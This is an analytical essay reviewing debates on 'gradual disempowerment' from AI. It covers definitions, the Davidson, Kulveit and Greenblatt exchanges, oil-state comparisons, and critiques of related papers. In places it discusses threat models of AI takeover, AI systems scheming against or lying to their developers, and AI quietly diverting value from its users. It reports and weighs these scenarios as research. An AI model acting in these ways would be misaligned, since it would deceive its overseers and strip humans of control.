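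Two ways of measuring influence give opposite answers here. Under the formula in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a person's disempowerment is negative if a benevolent adviser leaves them better off, by their initial goals, than they would have been alone. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), which studies how an AI assistant can reduce a bystander's influence, uses empowerment, the mutual information $I(A;S')$ between a person's actions $A$ and the later state of the world $S'$. This is roughly how much knowing the person's choice helps you predict what happens next.

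If a light follows its switch and a person is equally likely to choose on or off, their choice carries one bit of information about the light. If an assistant instead turns the light on at dusk whatever the person does with the switch, the mutual information between their choice and the light is zero, even though the room is as bright as they wanted. By the advice formula the person has lost nothing, but by the empowerment measure they have lost all their influence over the light.

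The usual answer is that delegation must remain revocable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that humans routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. By this standard, the person with the automatic light has lost control if they can't change its settings, and has otherwise only delegated it.

A formal right to revoke may not be enough. GideonF describes firms whose human boards keep a veto over their AI systems but stop using it, because any firm that uses its veto falls behind those that don't. The veto becomes "purely nominal". Every board might prefer that all of them slowed down together, but each would gain by letting the others go first. For GideonF, whether the disempowerment is permanent therefore depends on whether people can still act together to use their vetoes, however long automated firms have been running.

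Revocability cannot require being able to go back to doing everything by hand, though. Airline passengers could not fly the plane themselves, but we don't say that they have lost control of aviation, because they can choose another airline and vote for stricter rules. Similarly, people who couldn't run an economy without AI might still be able to replace one AI system with another or change its instructions. It matters how difficult or expensive this would be, but difficulty or expense alone does not show that they have lost control.

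The hardest case is an AI system that serves people perfectly and that nobody can remove. People's wants may change, and if the system stopped serving them, they could do nothing about it. A defender of delegation could still say that nothing is missing, since people get what they want. But the philosopher Philip Pettit holds that someone who could control you at will dominates you even if they never do it. Bales uses "domination" in the same way, then concentrates on cases where AI systems actually exercise the power. On Pettit's view, a kind and irremovable AI ruler has disempowered people, even if it has made them happy.

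### A definition that holds up

"Disempowerment" may be worth keeping as a term even though its meaning shifts. Collier and Mahon (1993, online 2013), in *Conceptual “Stretching” Revisited*, warn against applying Sartori's approach so strictly that researchers abandon a useful category too early. They note that some categories have a central case and several variants that share only some of its features, as "mother" covers birth mothers, adoptive mothers and stepmothers. "Disempowerment" could work the same way, with complete and permanent loss of control as the central case. That is fine for naming a field of research, but anyone who argues from disempowerment to existential catastrophe has to specify which variant they mean.

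*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives the best starting definition, because it requires that surviving humans both lose their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. In a comment on GideonF's post, David Manheim argues that "loss of control" is empty unless we know how much control people have now, and that even a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy cannot reliably make a particular company switch off a particular data centre. A definition should therefore depend on whether people can change the course of their institutions over time, not on whether they get their way on each issue. In another comment, Vladimir Nesov asks which civilisation people are supposed to control, since humans might govern a rich society of their own inside a larger one run by AI systems. Most countries today are in a similar position, and we do not usually say that they have lost control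 of themselves.

Together, these points mean that humanity has been disempowered when people can no longer change what their own economies, cultures and states do, by any means they could realistically coordinate to use, and have no realistic way of regaining that ability. Losing wages or income share does not meet this definition, though either might help to cause disempowerment. Handing decisions to AI systems that people can still redirect does not meet it either. If a few humans keep the ability and everyone else loses it, the problem is power concentration. Living under a benevolent ruler who cannot be removed does count as disempowerment, and so does living comfortably with no way to change course.

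Applying "realistically" still requires judgment, but the word is about as precise as Sartori's "hot" and "cold". The definition also leaves open whether disempowerment is bad, so Barnett could accept the definition and still welcome peaceful disempowerment.

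## Whether gradual disempowerment is a risk of its own

AI safety researchers were studying misalignment and power concentration well before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. The paper describes a separate risk only if all humans could plausibly lose control of their institutions without either one, meaning that AI systems do what people intended and yet no group of people, however small, stays in charge.

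Tom Davidson is skeptical in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He hadn't come across a version of the thesis that didn't depend on misalignment, disempowered everyone, and was about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or an AI-enabled coup. He could imagine all humans losing control even after researchers had solved alignment, but he guessed that this was ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. He had spent a couple of days on the paper and gave no calculation for the number. One of the paper's co-authors objected that a risk only has to be plausible enough to be worth considering, and Davidson qualified his wording. Even if his estimate is right, gradual disempowerment could still be a separate risk.

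### Who owns the machines

Davidson agrees that people may stop earning wages. But companies and computers will still need owners, who will be human by default, so he expects the money that used to go to workers to go to those owners. They could ask AI systems to invest it for them. Since only a small fraction of humans would own much capital, this strongly suggests that power would become concentrated, but humans would still control the economy.

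AI systems might earn wages too. Davidson expects those wages to fall to roughly the cost of running an AI system, because companies can quickly build more computers and run more copies. The economist Thomas Malthus argued similarly that human populations grow until wages buy only bare subsistence. An AI worker then couldn't save anything. A co-author replied that by the same reasoning companies could never grow, yet some earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and build lasting advantages. Davidson conceded that AI wages would probably settle slightly above the running cost.

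The size of the surplus matters a great deal. If AI systems held 1% of all capital and their holdings grew ten percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, they would own half of it in about fifty years, but with an advantage of one point it would take nearly five hundred. Davidson also thinks governments could tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, replied that taxes and share ownership both depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson asked why they would depend on it more than they do now. Another co-author answered that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This is a good reason to expect people without wages to be more vulnerable, but another human could easily be the one who takes the pension.

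The argument needs a reason for AI systems to end up with the power that workers lose. *Gradual Disempowerment* relies on competition, and *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a blog post written in support of the paper, applies the same reasoning to owners who let their AI systems act autonomously. The post, which is partly a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, calls the assumption that humans will own and therefore control all AI "obviously, centrally and very often false". Davidson had already considered this kind of competition, and pointed out that he could let his AI systems make as much money as possible without any oversight and still own the proceeds. So although competition gives owners a reason to stop supervising their AI systems, it isn't obvious why they would give up the profits.

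Kulveit's best answer is that money can belong to someone in name only. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. The monarch once had a lot of say over the revenue and could spend it, but now has almost no say over it.

### Who decides what people want

Davidson makes a similar argument about culture. If humans have most of the money, they decide what sells, even if AI systems produce everything. He grants that some people will fall for exploitative content, but he expects them to visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy the people who are flourishing.

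Kulveit thinks this treats people's tastes as fixed, as economists usually do, when culture largely forms them. Whoever produces most of the culture therefore helps to decide what buyers want. His example was the anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan, that influence right-wing discussion on American Twitter. He thinks these people affect Elon Musk's views, although they have almost no economic power and Musk is more than ten million times richer.

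Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems producing the culture. A co-author replied that humans already produce clickbait for money, and that companies competing for attention would tell their AI systems to make more of it. This seems right, and it shows that rich consumers don't automatically control culture. But all the influence in these examples belongs to humans, either poor people writing posts or shareholders profiting from them.

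One reader of the exchange thought kings were a closer parallel. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, partly because few people on its own side were as witty. The reader suspected that AI would end this shortage of wit. Even if groups that favoured human control paid for only 1% of AI-generated content, their material might be about as engaging as their opponents' 99%, and audiences could then choose the message they preferred.

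### Figureheads

Davidson finds the argument about the state persuasive for most citizens, but he doesn't see how it applies to the leaders of the United States and China or the heads of the main AI companies, perhaps a few dozen people in all. If alignment is solved, truthful AI advisers could warn them that they were about to lose control. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

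Kulveit replied that formal power may not remain real power. He gave the example of the British state, which does much of its work in the name of a king who decides very little. He expects a government's AI systems to be loyal to the institution, so that officials end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems were loyal to the president personally, the country would be moving towards dictatorship, and the rest of the state would resist. David Duvenaud, another co-author, made the same comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin, asking how kings who began with absolute power ended up with so little freedom to act.

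A reader objected that kings did not lose power quietly. The English executed Charles I and drove out James II, and the French executed Louis XVI, after which later British monarchs had good reason to give way peacefully. The reader thought the AI equivalent would be systems seizing some countries by force while the others surrendered, which is the traditional takeover scenario. The comparison has a further problem, because the power kings lost went to ministers, parliaments and voters. The history supports the claim that a ruler can keep an office and lose control of it, but it gives no example of an institution that escaped everyone's control. Kulveit suggests that leaders of large organisations often serve the organisation more than it serves them, but he illustrates this claim without establishing it.

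Another co-author suggested how leaders might knowingly lose control. Each might accept a bargain such as "I'll be rich and powerful for the next hundred years", after which an AI system takes over. Others would then have to accept similar bargains to keep up. To stop this together, leaders would also have to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating, and there is no obviously correct way to do that.

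### Three conditions

In a long comment on the LessWrong page for the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one reader listed three things that are true of the world now and that they expected to stay true:

- AI developers can easily prevent their systems from lying egregiously or tampering with measurements, if they want to.
- No powerful society gives highly productive AI systems human-like rights, especially strong property rights, before it is fairly confident that they share human values.
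- No global war breaks out in which people think that fighting is worth a decent chance of destroying humanity.

The reader was least sure of the first condition. They estimated perhaps a 20% chance that AI able to replace humans would scheme against its developers, and perhaps a 10% chance of serious lying for other reasons, despite some effort to prevent it. If all three conditions hold, however, owners and politicians will know what their AI systems are doing and can change them, and consumers can still choose what to watch and read. The reader therefore thought that some humans would then end up with a frightening amount of power, rather than everyone losing power.

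One of the co-authors mostly agreed with the conditions but could imagine serious disempowerment without any of them fully breaking down. On honesty, they argued that unethical businesses and mass manipulation do much of their harm without outright lies, by optimising ruthlessly and arranging facts to mislead. On property, they agreed that the law would probably deny AI systems strong rights, but expected competition to give the systems decision-making power anyway. They thought the property condition was the most important and would fail first. They added that the prospect of war could create bad incentives without any fighting.

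The co-author's best point was about effects that no single owner can stop. A chief executive who finds that one department is doing harm can close it, but if every competitor does the same harm to stay in business, closing it changes very little. The point is well supported, since pollution and overfishing work the same way, and it explains how an economy could keep doing something that most of its owners dislike.

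It doesn't explain why every human would lose. The reader answered that companies mostly serve their shareholders' interests, so AI-run companies should make some people enormously rich. They also asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed the starving instead of building gold statues of AI gods. They couldn't think of a story in which shareholders, taxpayers and corrupt politicians all ended up with nothing, and asked the co-authors for one.

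### What it means to solve alignment

Much of this disagreement depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit replied to Davidson's notes by separating two meanings. If an aligned system is one that does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad, he thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment don't require misalignment. If alignment means carrying out what humanity would want on full reflection, he agrees that they do. That stronger definition makes Davidson's first claim almost true automatically, because any loss of control that people would regret counts as misalignment. But Davidson said that even under the weaker definition he was much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI, so the two also disagree about what would happen.

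Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had a longer argument with one of the co-authors about the same question. He argued that shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their power, so each will reject arrangements that take it away, without needing to coordinate. If their AI systems do what they ask, some humans should keep most of the power. He considered it fine for AI systems to make the decisions, because what matters is "who ultimately gets to spend the profits". He admitted that, in principle, people's separate efforts to gain power could damage one another so much that nearly all the power ended up elsewhere, but he didn't think the paper had made that case.

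The co-author replied that even if AI systems reliably tried to do what their users wanted, people could still choose badly. An honest system might tell its user that it could build a successor that would let the user win but had only a 90% chance of being aligned. Many users would say yes. After seven such choices in a row, the chance that every successor was aligned would be $0.9^7$, or about 48%. The co-author also thought that checking whether a system is aligned would always take a lot of resources, and that people who skipped the checks would outcompete those who didn't.

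They illustrated this with two groups, A and B, each made up of humans and AI systems. Whichever group has more power at the end of a week survives. The humans in A ask their AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The humans in B ask for the same, but insist on staying in charge. The co-author predicted that A would survive and that its humans would no longer be in control.

Greenblatt thought the model was reasonable but wanted to change it so that B's humans ask their AI to make them as powerful as possible. If alignment is solved, B's AI can then compete exactly as A's does, while using a tiny fraction of its resources to keep the humans alive and letting them decide how the rest is eventually used. B loses almost nothing and has nearly a 50% chance of winning.

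He then supposed that alignment isn't solved, that B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead, and that B stops for a month to work on alignment. B now needs a lead of more than a month. In general, a delay of $d$ months, up to three, leaves B ahead with probability

$$P(\text{B ahead}) = \frac{3-d}{6}$$

which is $1/3$ for a delay of one month. Greenblatt gave the alignment work a 50% chance of succeeding, so the probability that B wins and its humans keep control is $1/3 \times 1/2 = 1/6$. That is three times worse than before. But B's humans lose because they failed to align their AI, or because A's humans didn't care about control, and Greenblatt didn't think either was well described as gradual disempowerment.

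He identified the crux as whether people must make sacrifices for alignment once or repeatedly. By his numbers, if aligning each new generation of AI delayed B by another month, B's chance of staying ahead would reach zero by the third generation. Neither he nor the co-author had evidence about how these sacrifices change as AI improves. If they do recur, the co-author has a real mechanism, but it works by making people use misaligned systems when they know how to build better ones. The co-author told Davidson much the same, naming large trade-offs between safety and performance as their "true objection".

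Another participant worried that even aligned AI would price humans out. In their example, a company that pays one human $5,000 a month and spends the same on five AI workers loses to one that spends the whole $10,000 on ten AI workers. Greenblatt accepted that everyone might quickly be out of work. He put the cost of feeding all humans at around 1% of GDP today, and argued that a few humans who kept control could cheaply support the rest. The participant replied that living as comfortably as people do now would cost far more, but now understood Greenblatt's view to be that most humans lose control and some keep it. They then asked whether a country that supported its people could survive against one that spent everything on power.

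### Davidson's best case for the thesis

Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the thesis. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of other firms adapting their models for customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they only partly serve the people who use them. Using them heavily is still the best way to get ahead, so people adopt beliefs that justify it, for example that AI systems deserve to pursue their own projects or that the distant future doesn't matter. Customers dislike AI that contradicts these beliefs, so developers gradually stop selling it. Eventually nobody can compete without AI systems that divert more than 99% of the value they create to purposes no human cares about.

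In this story, the people in charge fail to stop the process because there are hundreds of them and they distrust one another. They also have less reason to act because they aren't going to die. Their AI systems can't easily guarantee an agreement either. One country's AI would need to inspect the training data and code of another country's AI to know that it would comply, and the other country would refuse because it couldn't trust the inspector.

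Davidson concludes that this scenario is coherent but unlikely. Radical cultural change often happens as older generations die, and he doesn't expect that here. He also thinks fewer people will hold power, which would make it easier for them to cooperate. He doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for years while millions of AIs researched the problem. He argues that those AIs would either be aligned enough to make progress or misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which brings back the usual takeover scenario. He acknowledges, though, that alignment might get harder as AI becomes more capable.

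He compared the story to Paul Christiano's scenario in which humanity goes "out with a whimper". Collins (2026) calls that scenario a precursor of the thesis in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*. The scenario supports the claim that humans could lose control without any AI system seeking power, but it still involves misalignment, because the systems are pursuing aims that their users didn't intend.

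So Davidson tried another version, in which alignment is solved. Developers know how to build truthful AI but don't sell it because it makes them look bad, and they persuade themselves that their products are honest. Nobody receives a warning. A minority insists on truthful advisers and keeps its share of the world's wealth, but that share is under 1%. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought that employees would want truthful AI for themselves, and that systems trained to be accurate where customers can check might be accurate elsewhere too. This is the only version in the debate that clearly doesn't rely on misalignment, and it requires very many people to deceive themselves for a long time.

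### If it is only a lens

If Davidson is right that the gradual disempowerment thesis is mainly a way of looking at misalignment and power concentration, forecasters shouldn't add a probability for gradual disempowerment to their probabilities for those two risks, since they would be counting many of the same futures twice. One participant in the LessWrong discussion put about 40% on something like gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration or the loss of democracy, and about 10% on direct AI takeover. We can't infer from the 40% estimate how likely it is that all humans lose control, because it combines that outcome with rule by a few.

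The thesis would still change how people should think about misalignment. A commenter on Davidson's notes said that humans might survive fairly serious misalignment if the economy still needed them. A co-author agreed, adding that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. If AI does all the work, that protection disappears, and the same misalignment could do much more damage. The co-author who answered the three conditions was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because they think it makes an AI takeover more likely. Duvenaud called gradual disempowerment "perhaps a subset or extension" of the alignment problem in a forum comment.

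It would also change how people should think about power concentration. Davidson accepts that elites could let markets and cultural change disempower everyone else without anyone planning it, and calls this a very different mechanism from a coup with a similar result. Rules against coups wouldn't prevent it. He suggests that governments could give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns, so their incomes wouldn't depend on a new political decision every year.

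The disagreement has practical consequences for the choice of remedies. Davidson thinks people can leave much of the problem until it appears, and that keeping humans in jobs after strong evidence of alignment would probably do harm. The reader with the three conditions wants researchers to work on keeping those conditions true, because losing any of them would be catastrophic in many ways besides the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. Greenblatt thought that most of the paper's remedies wouldn't help with the catastrophes he considered likely, such as human power grabs and takeovers by misaligned AI. Yet his *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* recommends AI representatives, much like the AI delegates that Kulveit and colleagues propose, to help individual users manage their wealth and protect their votes.

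## Whether the research repeats economics and political science

Economists and political scientists would recognise much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe. The charge of repetition is that each mechanism in their account already has a name, a literature and some known weaknesses. If so, grouping the mechanisms under a new heading adds no knowledge, and some can be lost when writers borrow an old idea without mentioning the dispute about it.

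### Older names for the mechanisms

In 2018 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz described "worker-replacing technological change", in which machines take over people's work instead of making people better at it. They also suggested that if AI systems multiplied quickly, competition could push necessities beyond what humans can afford, and humans might be too weak to defend their property. This work covers much of what Kulveit and colleagues, who cite it, called absolute disempowerment in the economy seven years later.

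The argument that competition forces firms and states to hand control to AI also has predecessors. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson explained that the people who bear such a cost often fail to stop it because each would benefit whether or not she helped, so each leaves the effort to others. Political scientists have used similar reasoning about rivalry between states. MacInnes and colleagues argued in 2024 that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

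Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast and on too large a scale for humans to supervise. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Shareholders, for example, hire a manager who knows more about the business than they do and may want different things. Economists have spent decades working out when monitoring or performance pay helps.

The claim that companies will use their wealth to rewrite the law is about regulatory capture. In 1971 George Stigler argued that industries often obtain the regulation they want and benefit from it. Olson's reasoning helps explain why, since a few companies have a lot to gain from a rule while each voter loses only a little. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence public policy and public attitudes.

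They acknowledge some of these sources. They say they generalise earlier work on how AI affects each system in isolation, and they credit Korinek and Stiglitz, but they do not cite Olson. Omitting a well-known source does little harm if the reasoning is sound, but it matters more when researchers have tested the borrowed idea and disagreed about the result.

### What oil does to governments

That happened with the rentier state, the real-world comparison that Kulveit and colleagues rely on most. Hussein Mahdavy gave the term its current meaning in a 1970 study of Iran, where he used it for a state that receives substantial rents from foreigners. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi narrowed it to states where the money goes straight to the government and only a few people help produce it. Oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya.

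Scholars of the Middle East suggested several ways this money could hold back democracy. A government funded by oil can avoid taxing its people, and people who pay no tax may be less inclined to demand a say in government. It can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, prevent independent groups from forming, and pay for a larger army and police force. But nearly every government in the region was authoritarian, so it was hard to tell how much oil had contributed.

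The political scientist Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, widened the comparison to 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured the country's exports of oil, gas and coal as a percentage of GDP. He then tested whether those exports predicted the score five years later, after accounting for the country's income, its earlier score, the size of its Muslim population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

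They did. Each percentage point of GDP lowered the score by about 0.035, so a country as reliant on oil as Angola or Kuwait, at around 45%, would lose roughly 1.5 points. Oil also makes a country richer, though, and richer countries tend to be more democratic. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people with an average income of $1,720 that begins to export $10 billion of oil a year. Oil then makes up 22.5% of GDP and average income rises to $2,220, so the score changes by

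$$-0.0346 \times 22.5 + 0.922 \times \ln\frac{2220}{1720} \approx -0.54$$

The oil lowers the score by 0.78 points and the extra income raises it by 0.24. Ross estimates that the same discovery would lower the score by about 0.93 points in a country with an average income of $800, but by only 0.16 in a country with an income of $8,000.

Exports of food and other farm goods did not reduce democracy. Ross took this to support the theory, because farming needs many more workers than oil does to produce the same income. This comparison is probably the closest the older literature comes to testing implicit alignment, although farming and oil also differ in that farm income goes mostly to private owners and oil income mostly to the state.

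The evidence linking taxes to representation was weaker. When Ross added taxes to his model, oil's estimated effect shrank by only 17%, and taxes stopped predicting democracy when he allowed two or three years for them to have an effect. John Waterbury, whom he quotes, had argued that heavy taxes in the Middle East provoked revolts but never produced pressure for democracy. This is a problem for Kulveit and colleagues' case against relying on redistribution, because that case depends heavily on taxation keeping governments accountable.

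### The case against the oil curse

A bigger problem is that oil no longer had a significant effect when Ross used fixed effects, a method that compares each country only with itself over time. He reports this result in a footnote to his article.

Suppose country A scores 2 both before and after it finds oil, while country B has no oil and always scores 8. A researcher who compares the two countries may blame oil for the six-point gap. A researcher who follows each country over time sees no change in either and concludes that something else explains the gap, such as their earlier history. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a bad government that ruins the rest of its economy will end up more reliant on oil.

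Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made this their main objection. Their data on resource wealth ran from 1800 to 2006, so they could follow countries from before those countries relied on resources, whereas Ross had covered only 27 years. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to bring authoritarian rule, whether they used statistical models or graphed each country separately. In many of their models, greater resource wealth was associated with more democracy.

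But following countries over time can miss a real effect. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before it exported oil and is one now, so tracking it over time shows no effect of oil, yet oil may be the reason it is still a monarchy. To detect that, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without oil. Haber and Menaldo constructed such comparisons, but any estimate of this kind is open to dispute.

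Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data. They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but found that oil had clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. They argue that foreign companies took most of the profits until governments in oil-producing countries seized control of them in the 1970s. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross considered the evidence robust that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. That claim is narrower than the one many people remember, since oil could keep dictators in power without turning any democracy into a dictatorship.

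### What this does to the claim about AI

Kulveit and colleagues cite Beblawi and Luciani's 1987 book on rentier states and none of the later statistical work. Readers therefore learn how the mechanism is supposed to work, but not that political scientists have argued for years about how far it works that way.

The strongest surviving evidence is about dictatorships, while much of what Kulveit and colleagues predict is about democracies that keep their elections but gradually stop responding to citizens. Ross observed that large oil discoveries seemed to do no harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, it should help the Chinese government stay in power and have much less effect on American democracy.

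The effects in Ross's model are also modest. If we treat the whole economy of the imaginary country whose output grew tenfold once AI did all the work as oil exports, the model subtracts 3.5 points for the AI income and adds 2.1 for the growth, a net loss of about 1.3 points out of ten after five years. The model can't be trusted that far outside its data. Still, anyone who cites oil states as evidence that people would lose nearly all their influence should explain why AI's effect would be so much bigger.

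A reasonable answer is that oil replaces only taxpayers, while AI could replace soldiers and officials too, so the oil evidence might understate the danger. But then the rentier state only illustrates the argument about AI. It shows what can happen when a government no longer depends on its people for taxes, while the argument is about what happens when a government does not need them for anything.

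Andersen and Ross's explanation may be more useful than the analogy, because it suggests looking at who receives the profits. The comparison with oil states is close if governments own the AI systems or take most of the earnings, but regulatory capture theory fits better if private companies keep the money.

### Policy myopia as disempowerment

It is easier to check whether a paper relabels an existing idea when it starts from a concept that already has a name. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, starts from policy myopia, the tendency of governments to deal with visible crises and neglect larger problems that are not yet visible. Most writers treat this as a failure of attention, but Sahoo calls it the primary mechanism of gradual disempowerment once AI systems allocate public resources. Sahoo argues that AI systems amplify whatever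 provokes outrage, agencies move their experts from prevention to emergencies, and officials eventually lose the ability to challenge the AI's recommendations.

Sahoo describes this ability, human decision-making capacity $C$, with the equation

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t)$$

Here $D_t$ is the share of decisions that people have delegated to AI, and $U_t$ is 1 when human capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. With Sahoo's main values, $\delta = 0.08$ and $\alpha = 0.09$, a government that delegates everything loses 17% of its remaining capacity every year.

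The equation has no term for training, hiring or reform, or anything else that would let capacity grow, so any steady amount of delegation eventually reduces capacity to almost nothing. Sahoo tries slow, medium and fast rates of loss and finds a point of no return each time, after 40 to 50, 15 to 20 and 8 to 12 years respectively. Sahoo presents this as a sign that the conclusion is robust, but the equation guarantees it. If we put the point of no return at 6% of the original capacity, simple arithmetic gives about 55, 15 and 8 years. Sahoo also reports that a full set of reforms would let capacity recover, which the printed equation cannot produce.

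The rates come from older research on topics such as outsourcing and prison privatisation, and some of it is a poor fit. One source for the loss of skills through disuse is a psychology paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. Sahoo also cites an article by Leggett as a study of succession in organisations, but Kulveit and colleagues cite the same article for its argument that corporate capitalism works against human welfare.

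Sahoo tests the theory on the United States federal budget. By the paper's classification, spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and never recovered from the financial crisis. Sahoo also reports that prevention fell from 86% of federal spending to 52%, which cannot be right, because the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007 and $150 billion is only around 5% of that. Even if the figures were sound, they would support the old idea that crises crowd out prevention. They don't test what Sahoo adds to it, because AI systems were not allocating the federal budget in those years.

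Sahoo predicts that officials will challenge AI recommendations less and less often, even where they have a formal right to do so. The ordinary theory of policy myopia doesn't predict this, so of the paper's proposed indicators, this one could better show whether the paper adds to that theory. An agency that logs its officials' decisions could check the prediction.

### What the older theories lack

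Defenders of the structural account can point to three things that may be new: human labour becoming worth almost nothing, several systems failing together, and AI systems acting for themselves.

Economists already model a world without valuable labour. Korinek and Suh have simulated one, and their simulations inspired the wage model that Kulveit and colleagues use. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In this model, wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero.

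Political economists have a model that covers the corresponding change in politics, although they built it for other purposes. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that elites share their wealth when they fear a revolution. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, uses this theory to help explain why capitalism has survived so many predictions of its end, and concludes that elites redistribute exactly as much as the threat of revolution requires. In a simplified version, an elite pays each citizen

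$$T = \max(0,\; pR - c)$$

where $R$ is what she would gain from a successful revolt, $p$ is the chance of success and $c$ is what it costs her to take part. If $R$ is $50,000, $c$ is $5,000 and $p$ is 30%, she gets $10,000. If automated surveillance cuts $p$ to 10%, she gets nothing, even though a revolt could still succeed. So the older theory already predicts that citizens lose out when AI protects the government from them, and it adds that they could lose everything well before revolt became impossible.

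Economics can also treat AI as an actor without much change. Economic models need something that earns, owns and spends, and it matters little whether that is a person, a company or a machine. Korinek and Stiglitz had already written about AI systems that compete with humans for resources. The hard part is saying what AI systems would want to buy, which Kulveit and colleagues leave mostly open.

The failure of several systems together is a better candidate for an original contribution. Each older theory tends to assume that the rest of society stays the same. An economist worried about wages can recommend taxing the machines and paying everyone an income, but the theories of capture and the rentier state both give reason to doubt that remedy. If the economy, the state and culture each had a 20% chance of failing for unrelated reasons, all three would fail together 0.8% of the time. If they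 share a cause, the chance could be as high as 20%.

*Why Nations Fail* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2012) already described how bad political and economic institutions keep each other in place. Kulveit and colleagues add culture and a cause that could weaken all three systems at once.

### A test of novelty

Combining known theories can still produce something new, and Ova's paper is a useful standard because its author, an independent researcher, admits that most of its parts are known or nearly known. Combining them gives an estimate he has not seen elsewhere of how long an opportunity for revolution lasts. He assumes that people revolt after a sharp fall in living standards and gradually get used to the fall, so the opportunity ends by itself. It lasts about four years if half of the sense of loss fades in 1.4 years, and about nine if that takes 3.1 years. Ova may be wrong, but historians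 can compare these figures with the dates of actual revolutions.

The structural account should have to meet the same standard, by predicting something that its source theories do not. One candidate is that losses compound. Let $E$ stand for how little the economy needs human labour and $P$ for how little the state needs its people, and suppose that citizens' loss of influence is

$$L = aE + bP + dEP$$

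Economists can try to estimate $a$ and political scientists $b$. If $d$ is zero, the structural account is just the sum of the economic and political ones. Kulveit and colleagues' argument needs $d$ to be clearly positive, but a positive $d$ would not show that the research is new, because Acemoglu and Robinson would expect one too.

Kulveit and colleagues make a more distinctive prediction, that even the people who gain at first will eventually lose control, even if their AI systems do what they intended. In nearly all of the older theories, some humans gain what others lose. Shareholders profit when a company captures its regulator, managers benefit when their employers cannot watch them, and ruling families keep the oil money. The exception is Korinek and Stiglitz's scenario in which AI systems outcompete everybody.

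Researchers could start by looking in companies for cases where people lose control and no other group of people gains it. They could compare firms that have automated their management to different degrees, and record what happens when a board tries to reverse an important decision. Principal-agent theory predicts that boards will sometimes fail and that managers will have gained the control the boards lost. If boards and managers in the most automated firms both failed, and no other group of people had gained control, the structural account would have predicted something that most of its sources did not. If some group of people had always gained control, the older theories would be enough to explain the results.

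## The critique from science and technology studies and AI ethics

Economists and political scientists mostly study the effects of new machines or sources of revenue, while science and technology studies (STS) examines how societies and technologies shape each other, including who decides to build a machine and how people use it. American telephone companies, for example, first sold the telephone as a business tool and discouraged customers from chatting on it. Customers chatted anyway, and the companies eventually advertised the telephone for that purpose.

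*The Effects of Technology and Innovation on Society* (2013) dates the first STS studies to the early 1970s. From the mid-1980s, British researchers in the social shaping of technology movement argued that users adapt the machines they are given. *The Concept of Appropriation as a Heuristic* (2008) describes them as reacting against followers of Harry Braverman, a Marxist writer on work, whom they considered too deterministic. The sociotechnical critique of AI applies the same reasoning to algorithms. It holds that the effects of a hiring system, for example, depend on the employer, the law and the applicants as well as the code.

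Scholars in this tradition can complain that structural AI risk researchers came late to a subject others had developed and gave them little credit. They can also complain that the researchers get the subject wrong, and either complaint could be fair without the other.

### Winner and Young

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner described a mechanical tomato harvester, developed by University of California researchers, that was too expensive for small farms. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s, even as it produced more tomatoes. Winner blamed a continuing process in which research, invention and profit reinforced one another, rather than a plot. This is a structural harm by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, since a different engineer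 or farmer would have changed little. Winner wrote about it 39 years before they named the category.

The philosopher Iris Marion Young worked out the moral side in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy can't find anywhere affordable near her job, so she spends her savings on a car and then can't pay the deposit that landlords want. Everyone she deals with acts legally, and most treat her decently, yet she faces homelessness. Young calls this structural injustice.

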